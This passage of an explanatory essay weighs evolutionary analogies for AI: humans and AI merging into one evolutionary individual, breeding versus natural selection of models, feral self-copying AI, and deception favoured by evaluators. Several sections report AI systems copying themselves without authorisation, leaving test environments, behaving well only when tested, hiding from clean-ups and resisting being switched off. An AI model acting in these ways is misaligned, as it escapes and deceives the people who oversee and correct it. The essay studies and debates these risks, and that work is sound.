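It is also unclear whether the personas inherit anything from one another. Similar personas could appear in many chats simply because the same model responds similarly to people with similar interests. Researchers could test this by starting some new chats with seeds and others with equally mystical texts by other writers. If only the seeds reproduced a persona's particular traits, that would be a form of inheritance. Selection could then favour the versions that users were most likely to repost.

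## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Chatbot personas that passed on their traits would still reproduce separately from the people who spread them. Some biologists ask whether people and AI could instead come to reproduce together. The combination could then become a single evolutionary individual, with selection acting on it as a whole.

### How separate organisms become one

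One evolutionary individual can contain others. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) compares this arrangement to Russian dolls. A honeybee colony contains bees, bees contain cells, and cells contain mitochondria and chromosomes. Several times in the history of life, units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce together.

Some of these unions, which biologists call fraternal, joined relatives. The cells in an animal's body descend from one fertilized egg, so a skin cell that leaves no lasting descendants still helps copies of its genes to reproduce through eggs or sperm. Egalitarian unions join unlike partners, as when a bacterium became the mitochondrion, though the partners need not have equal power. Each partner could gain by leaving more descendants at the other's expense, so something has to tie their reproduction together.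 New pairs must also resemble the pairs that produced them, or selection among pairs would have no lasting effect.

Rainey thinks people are extremely unlikely to form a fraternal union like a beehive, in which a few members do all the breeding. A union with AI would be egalitarian, and outside conditions could tie the partners together at first. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell showed how this can happen with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They grew mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the mixtures and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones.

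The green strain grew faster, and when the researchers chose the surviving mixtures at random, it had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both strains persisted. The strains had no tie to each other, but the researchers' rule made the mixtures reproduce as units. Rainey expects that bacteria kept under such a rule would eventually evolve ways of staying together without it. Laws or customs could impose a similar rule on people and AI.

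### AI as the informational centre

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe a possible future in which AI becomes an "informational center" that coordinates human behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supply reproduction, energy and bodies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some early signs of this, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. But influence and dependence are not enough to create a new individual, since people also depend on wheat without forming one with it.

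Rainey and Hochberg compare this arrangement to the cell, with AI as the nucleus and people as the mitochondria. They acknowledge that the mitochondrion's ancestor was an independent organism, whereas people created AI. The comparison is also loose because the nucleus controls how mitochondria reproduce, but the human–AI union would reproduce through people, who would therefore start with a power that mitochondria have lost.

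### When something produced from within becomes an antagonist

A later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), examines what can happen to things a lineage produces from within itself. Most remain part of the life that produced them. A duplicated gene stays in the genome, and tools and language change how people live without forming a new individual with them.

Transmissible cancers are an exception. Most cancers die with the animal they arose in, but in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells can pass to another animal and grow there. Dogs spread them mainly by mating, and devils by biting. One tumour lineage has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years, evolving by natural selection as a parasite of other dogs.

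The outcome can also be cooperative. In laboratory experiments that Rainey describes, mutant bacteria that exploited their group could later found new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. AI's human origin therefore doesn't show whether it would become a partner or an antagonist. The cancer suggests that the danger is greater if AI can spread even when the people it depends on are not doing well.

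### AI that persists without reproducing

Rainey describes three routes that might lead to a human–AI individual. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict this will happen.

In one route, AI persists and changes but does not reproduce. Developers retrain a system and keep the improvements, as they do with current language models. Rainey thinks these models broadly fit this route, though researchers disagree about whether AI evolves by natural selection. In this route, people who worked well with the system might have more children than those who did not.

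Researchers could test whether inherited traits that help people work with AI also predict how many children they have. Even a strong link would show only that AI had changed the conditions of human evolution. The human–AI composite would not be reproducing, because many generations of people would share one lasting AI system. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

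### Partnerships with AI lineages

In another route, AI systems reproduce by themselves, pass variations on to their copies, and form lasting partnerships with people. A human-AI pair would reproduce as a unit only if the person's descendants stayed with the AI's descendants. To show that this had happened, researchers would need to trace both family trees and find that they branched together, as those of aphids and their inherited bacteria largely do.

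If each generation chose its AI afresh, as young jellyfish pick up algae from the sea, the result could be a lasting mutualism but not a new individual. Rainey warns that independent AI lineages could evolve interests that conflict with people's. Sanctions or partner choice might then be needed to keep the partnership cooperative.

### AI that children inherit

Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual. If a law gave every child a copy of the AI system their parents had used, including what it had learned from them, each family would pass on a combination of people and AI. Some combinations might lead to more children than others. The combination would then reproduce, although the AI never entered an egg or sperm. Parents already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

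To show that humans and AI were becoming one evolutionary individual, researchers would have to find that children's AI systems resembled their parents' systems more than strangers' systems. The differences between families' systems would also have to affect how many children people had, and last until those children became parents. Commercial updates would tend to erase these differences. If each yearly update removed a tenth of what distinguished one family's system from the others, only about 7 percent of the difference would remain after 25 years.

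Rainey argues that AI differs from other tools parents can hand down, such as hammers. A hammer barely responds to its user, while AI can learn from people and immediately influence what they do. That could make people and AI dependent on each other much faster. It could also make the inheritance easy to abuse, because a government or religious group could change the systems that children receive.

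Selection on families would still be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take 875 to 1,050 years. The researchers also discarded half of the mixtures in every round, which is far stronger selection than human families normally experience.

### Businesses that copy themselves

Selection could act faster on businesses. Companies vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring, because training new staff and transferring a way of operating take a lot of work. Rainey suggests AI could make this easier by storing a company's routines and knowledge in a form that others can copy.

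Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops this idea in a preliminary theoretical analysis. A company could copy the AI agents that had learned how it worked, then hire and train people to work with them. Companies that earned too little could not afford to copy themselves, so profitable ways of working would spread. The human-AI composite would reproduce if new companies reliably inherited their parent company's methods. Researchers would have to distinguish this inheritance from ordinary imitation between competitors.

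These companies would recruit people rather than inherit them, so their success would not depend on whether employees had children. Rainey expects that they would favour employees who complied with the AI's routines. Suppose that companies whose staff always followed the AI and companies whose staff could overrule it started out equally common, and that the compliant kind left 10 percent more successors each year. After 20 years, 87 percent of companies would be compliant. If the 10 percent advantage were instead in the number of children families had, the same shift would take 20 human generations, or 500 to 600 years. Selection would not depend on whether people were living well in either case.

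### Merging as an alternative to domination and tool use

Other researchers are more hopeful about merging with AI and draw on symbiogenesis, in which organisms merge to form a new kind of organism. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that met on September 17 and 18, 2026, to discuss symbiogenesis as an alternative to the familiar ideas that AI will dominate people or serve them as a tool. James Evans, one of the organizers, said that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The group plans to publish a position paper.

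Google partly funded the meeting. Two of its four organizers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan, work for the company, and the other two, Evans and Benjamin Bratton, are affiliated with a Google research team. Google could benefit if people came to see closer integration with AI as natural, though this does not make the organizers' argument wrong.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that greater intelligence will come from societies of people and AI systems, not from one enormous mind. They point out that human intelligence has long been collective. A Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding its effect on the economy. They also cite their own research, in which AI models that reason step by step produced something like a debate among several viewpoints. Strengthening this debate made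 the models more accurate.

That finding supports the value of different viewpoints, but it does not show that people must supply them, since the models produced the debate by themselves. Evans and colleagues rely on institutions to keep people involved and to limit the power of any one system. For example, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring system discriminates against some applicants.

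In one proposal, people would move in and out of several combinations of people and AI, called "centaurs", every day. Such centaurs would not be evolutionary individuals. An employee who can leave one team for another has a freedom that mitochondria lost when they became part of the cell. The proposal is attractive largely because people could leave, so biological mergers that ended this freedom are poor evidence for the proposal.

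### Whether a stable union would be good for people

Hochberg acknowledges that many of the great evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg also says that they led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation" and that a union with AI would not necessarily be threatening. *Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism* goes further, arguing that only close integration would be stable in a future that includes people.

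But a union can become stable because one partner can no longer resist or leave. Genes on a chromosome mostly cannot copy themselves separately, and most cells in an animal's body cannot give rise to a new animal. These limits reduce conflict within the whole, whether or not they benefit the parts. A stable union can still lose a part, as happened when some insects replaced their old bacterial partners.

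People would probably still have their own experiences inside such a union. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. Shi describes the closest form of integration as one in which people and AI jointly maintain memories that each can revise, and finds that nobody has yet established such a case. Until someone does, a union could succeed as a whole while many of the people in it were miserable.

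The more pessimistic view also goes beyond the evidence. Rainey warns that people could end up in an essential but subordinate role, like mitochondria. Rao (2026) assigns people the same role in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* but considers it neither good nor bad in itself. But in the cell, the host's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, and the bacterium that joined it became the subordinate partner. If people are the host and AI is the newcomer, the analogy could just as easily imply that people would be in charge. The outcome would depend on who controlled reproduction and the flow of information.

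Agüera y Arcas accepts that people lose some individual skills as technology advances, but believes the collective benefits outweigh these losses in the long run. At an event described in the Long Now Foundation's *On Interdependence* (2026), the writer Baratunde Thurston did not dispute this but asked who would control the loss of abilities and agency. Long-run benefits may come too late for the people who bear the losses, as they did for many early farmers.

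Vie McCoy proposes that people enhance themselves to keep pace with AI. In posts on X on December 4, 2026, McCoy announced leaving a research job at OpenAI to work on this plan, called Coevolution. McCoy fears that machines will rule and people will live like animals in a zoo, and wants AI developers to slow down while people use neurotechnology to become more intelligent. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a company that develops connections between brains and computers (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026).

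More intelligent people might be better at judging AI systems and refusing bad terms. But an implant could make them more dependent if its maker controlled the updates, or if they could no longer think well without it. The plan would better protect people's independence if the implants worked without the maker's servers and people could remove them without losing abilities they had before.

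## Where the biological comparison fails

Organelles, crops and livestock pass on their traits through genes, whereas developers copy AI systems, engineers redesign them, and companies own them. Some of these differences make biology a poor guide to AI, while others make the comparison more worrying or only speed up the process it describes.

### Breeding or natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect their survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, and that competition will therefore favour selfish, power-seeking ones.

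Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too. People killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so selection favoured docility. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to release and build on, and they have reason to reject systems that deceive or disobey. If domestication means control of reproduction, then AI is domesticated. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be unsafe, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral, reproducing and competing outside human control.

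The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts "breeder" conditions, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They report that even very simple programs evolve cheating and deception under ecosystem conditions, and warn that AI development is moving toward those conditions.

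Boudry disagreed with Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 commentary in the same journal. Boudry's longer essay behind the commentary, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses one of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward ecosystem conditions. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants, so the process is still breeding.

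The two sides also disagree about the effects of selecting for intelligence. Breeders chose animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not help the animals escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code and use other computers. The chess example shows that ability need not produce a drive to escape, but it does not show that people could easily stop an agent that had such a drive.

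Control is also divided among many people. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and users may select for traits that the developer tried to remove. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. The comparison is fair, and it shows that having many breeders does not make selection blind. But it offers little reassurance about safety, because one careless breeder could release a dangerous system even if all the others selected for docility.

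### Breeders see behaviour, not its causes

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding AI can go wrong even under full human control. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, but the system would fail about 1,000 times in 100 million tasks.

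Boudry acknowledges this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous. The worry is stronger for AI because an AI system, unlike a potato, might behave well only when tested.

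Selection can also produce traits nobody wanted, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

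Across ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that charged for errors and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the one that charged for tokens. Agents that wrote out less of their working used fewer tokens but made more mistakes. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" appeared in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had told the agents how they earned money. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so rewriting the instructions alone did not cause the drop.

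The setting was artificial, since few customers would knowingly pay as much for wrong answers as for right ones. But customers can't always check, and most AI companies have reason to save tokens. Similarly, selecting broiler chickens for fast growth also produced lame birds. In both cases people had full control over reproduction and still got a trait they had not chosen.

The experiment also bears on how long harmful traits take to evolve. Boudry expects a desire for self-preservation to need either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. In the experiment, careless answers spread within 25 rounds, probably because the model could already answer with or without showing its working. Other behaviour that a model has already learned from human writing might spread just as quickly if rewarded.

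### When deception pays

Boudry argues that today's language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. In biology, a deceiver gains survival or offspring at another's expense. A moth's false eyespots count as deception because they helped its ancestors leave more descendants, but Boudry thinks a chatbot gains nothing comparable by fooling its user.

This claim is too strong if developers train new versions on users' ratings, because misleading answers that earn high ratings then become more common. Boudry can reply that companies select against deception by retraining models when they find it, but retraining penalizes only the deception they detect and could favour versions that are harder to catch.

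*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. Suppose evaluators give one system eight units for its real ability and another nine: seven for its ability and two because it fooled them. The deceptive system gets more computing power although it is less capable. Harris proves that when deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution favours both capability and deception.

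Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. That would help where people can define the task precisely. But in the simulated market, the number of tokens was a bad measure of the quality of work, even though it was objective.

### What going feral would require

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. Readers of Boudry's essay added that AI agents had already left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. These reports are hard to reconcile with Boudry's statement that AI has been under "total domestication" throughout its history.

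Escaped AI systems would become a feral population only if they also obtained computing power, kept copying themselves, and passed on differences that affected which copies lasted. People still decide which models to develop, so the comparison with breeding remains reasonable. But the escapes show that developers do not always control where their systems go or what they do there.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem conditions until they can measure it. It also argues that risk assessments should cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. One possible measure is how long copies of an agent could keep running and reproducing without anyone paying for their computers.

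Feral AI would differ from a wild species because it would start with traits that people had selected. A reader of Boudry's earlier essay pointed out that feral dogs are still much friendlier to people than wolves are. Feral AI might also start out fairly docile, but attempts to remove it could change that. For example, each clean-up might delete 99 percent of ordinary copies but only 90 percent of a variant that hides better. If there were initially 1,000 ordinary copies for each copy of the variant, and both regrew at the same rate between clean-ups, they would be equally common after three clean-ups. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

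Boudry accepts this argument and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI would help people hunt down the rest. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The parasite argument offers only limited reassurance. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, so the parasites available to study are mostly those that left some hosts alive. Feral AI that could run its own power stations and repair its own hardware would not depend on humans for survival. Parasites can also cause great suffering without endangering the host species. Boudry's comparison with antivirus software is more useful, because people can deliberately improve their defences, but it assumes that the defending AI keeps up with feral AI and stays loyal to people.

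### Copying what a system has learned

Like Farmer and Belin, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects AI to evolve fast partly because it can inherit acquired traits (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). If a trade takes five years to learn, 1,000 apprentices need 5,000 years of training between them. An AI system could learn the trade once, and developers could then copy it 1,000 times.

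This mainly shortens the timescale, but it also means every copy can have the same weakness, as most American maize did in the 1970 epidemic.

Useful parts also move between AI lineages. Companies borrow one another's methods, and anyone can reuse a model with published weights. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixes the lines of descent so much that natural selection has less effect. The mixing weakens comparisons that treat each AI lineage as a separate species, including the population model of humans and AI.

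But selection can also act on the parts that move between lineages. In the fertilized clover fields, a plasmid that made bacteria worse partners could pass from one bacterium to another. Similarly, a training method that made chatbots more addictive, or one that made them safer, could spread between competing companies. Sharing parts therefore makes lineages less independent but not necessarily less harmful.

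### Design and speed

Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, whereas engineers choose changes they expect to work and can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference between AI development and typical Darwinian evolution. They expect self-improving AI systems to plan their changes too.

This weakens the argument that evolution will make AI selfish. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that AI will behave like an organism, because natural selection shaped human goals around reproduction, while engineers shape AI's goals. But planning can serve any goal, so the absence of blind selection does not make AI safe. An AI system might resist being switched off just because that would prevent it from finishing its task. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument, known as instrumental convergence, out of their paper,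 and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative.

Design doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. In Harris's model, each program could design a slightly worse successor, and fitness could fall to zero. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. These copies preserve past successes while other programs try something new. But fitness in the model means the computing power that people allocate, so a population could reach maximum fitness by pleasing evaluators instead of helping anyone.

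The speed of AI evolution changes the timescale of every biological comparison. It can also affect the outcome, because people need time to notice harm and respond. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, three to twelve generations pass while lawmakers spend three years writing a law. Rules that apply to whatever system is in use would last longer than rules written for a particular model.

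### Which partner can predict the other

People have generally predicted their crops, animals and tools better than the reverse. Breeders, for example, could usually predict what their animals would do, while the animals understood little about the breeders' plans. AI may be the first partner to predict people better than they can predict it. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, proposes that such differences in predictive ability help determine whether a relationship is cooperative or predatory, how stable it is and who has more power.

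Loewith classifies prediction by depth, from following fixed rules to a speculative form of mind reading, and maps past, present and possible future relationships by how well each side predicts the other. This scheme is a hypothesis and a way to sort cases, and it does not measure which side has the advantage today.

If Loewith is right, the breeding comparison fails in an important respect, because an AI system, unlike a sheep, might work out what it is being selected for. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system could hide its motives to avoid rejection, but object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection applies to the claim that natural selection would create selfish AI. It is much less reassuring if a system has acquired harmful goals in some other way, such as through a mistake in training.

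Better prediction can also change how partners divide their gains. Suppose a service costs $60 to provide and is worth $100 to a customer. At a price of $80, each side gains $20. If the seller's AI could predict the most this customer would pay, the seller might charge $99. Both would still benefit, but the seller would gain $39 and the customer $1. Better prediction could also help a doctor's AI notice an illness early, so the effect depends on what the system predicts and for whom.

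People can sometimes regain an advantage over AI, as *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) describes in the board game Go. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo surprised experts with a new kind of move against the champion Lee Sedol. Lee lost the match but won one game with an equally unexpected move. Researchers later used AI to find a weakness in Go programs strong enough to beat any human, and taught amateurs to exploit it.

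Go is a favourable case for people because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and anyone can study a lost game and try again. The amateurs also needed another AI system to find the weakness. People may therefore keep up with AI only if they have AI they can trust.

### Who the partner is

A farmer's partner is the cow, but a chatbot user's partner is harder to identify. The model answers the user, but a company owns it, collects the fees and decides how to change it. A state may regulate the company, buy its services or take control of it. A gain for one of these parties is not necessarily a gain for the others.

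The choice of partner affects which sanctions could work. If customers leave, the lost income may lead a company to change its model. But if users enjoy a model that harms other people, the company may have little reason to act. A government could fine the company, but citizens would then depend on the government to act for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, warns that such institutions may neglect people they no longer need as workers, taxpayers, consumers or soldiers. If a state gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by a tenth of workers cuts its revenue by about 8 percent. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10 percent, the same strike would cut it by about 1 percent.

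This resembles the way fertilizer made clover's bacteria less valuable, but it requires neither biological evolution nor disobedient AI. Even if Boudry is right that AI will remain domesticated, most people could still lose power to whoever owns it, because an obedient AI would serve its owner rather than everyone else.

The argument has limits, because institutions already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Laws, elections and moral beliefs can protect people who have no economic power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections also depend on human participation. Present-day support for pensioners is encouraging, but it comes from states that still need most of their other citizens, and no one has observed a modern state that could do without nearly all of its people.

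### Bargaining, laws and refusal

Evidence from domestication may make people look more helpless than they are, because people, unlike crops and farm animals, can agree on terms, vote for laws and refuse to use a product.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines that neglected safety risked losing passengers and paying damages. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation.

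AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has many more uses and its workings are less well understood. The people at risk may also not be the customers. Passengers have an obvious reason to avoid an unsafe airline, but a company that buys a cheap AI agent might not suffer if the agent harms strangers. Customers would then press less for safety, which would depend more on regulation and legal liability.

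Competition can also make it expensive for one company to be careful. Suppose each of ten companies can save $2 million by skipping a safety test, and each skipped test causes $5 million of expected damage, shared equally among the ten. A company that skips the test bears only $500,000 of the damage it causes, so it comes out $1.5 million ahead. But if all ten skip it, each bears $5 million of damage and is $3 million worse off than if all had tested. A law requiring the test would benefit all of them, although a company not covered by the law could still undercut the rest.

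Competition can hurt individual workers who refuse to use AI, as it hurt foragers who lived near farmers. The freedom to refuse is more useful when people still have a workable alternative and can act together.

Despite their disagreements, Müller's group and Boudry both support preventing self-replicating AI agents from spreading freely. Müller and colleagues also want developers to treat variants of AI models as genetic material and control their replication. They argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should act before the evidence is certain. Boudry objects that this precautionary principle leaves out the benefits people lose when a technology is delayed, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may justify a stricter rule. A ban on agents that replicate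 without supervision would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on AI in general, so it is easier to justify under either view.

### Choosing an analogy to fit a conclusion

A biological comparison supports a forecast about AI only if AI shares the feature that produced the biological outcome. Biology has enough partnerships to illustrate almost any forecast. An optimist can cite pet dogs and a pessimist can cite antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and both would be right about the biology.

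| Comparison | Forecast | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs bred for docility | AI will stay obedient | Breeders can detect disobedience and control the copies |
| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria | Attempts at control will produce AI that evades them | Some copies survive and pass on what helped them |
| Mitochondria | People will become parts of a larger individual | People and AI reproduce together |
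| Working horses | People will lose their place when AI can do their work | People have no other source of power |

Müller and colleagues warned that AI may be approaching a "Wuhan moment." Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry then doubted that anyone had known all the ways such diseases could arise. The virus is a poor model of how AI evolves, but it could still be a useful example of a neglected warning.

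One safeguard is to name the feature that matters before choosing a species, and then look for a species that shares the feature but had a different fate. Fighting dogs, which people bred to be dangerous, are one such case for testing the argument that human control of breeding makes AI safe. For the argument that AI will discard people once it no longer needs their work, a useful test is companion horses, which people kept after engines replaced their labour.
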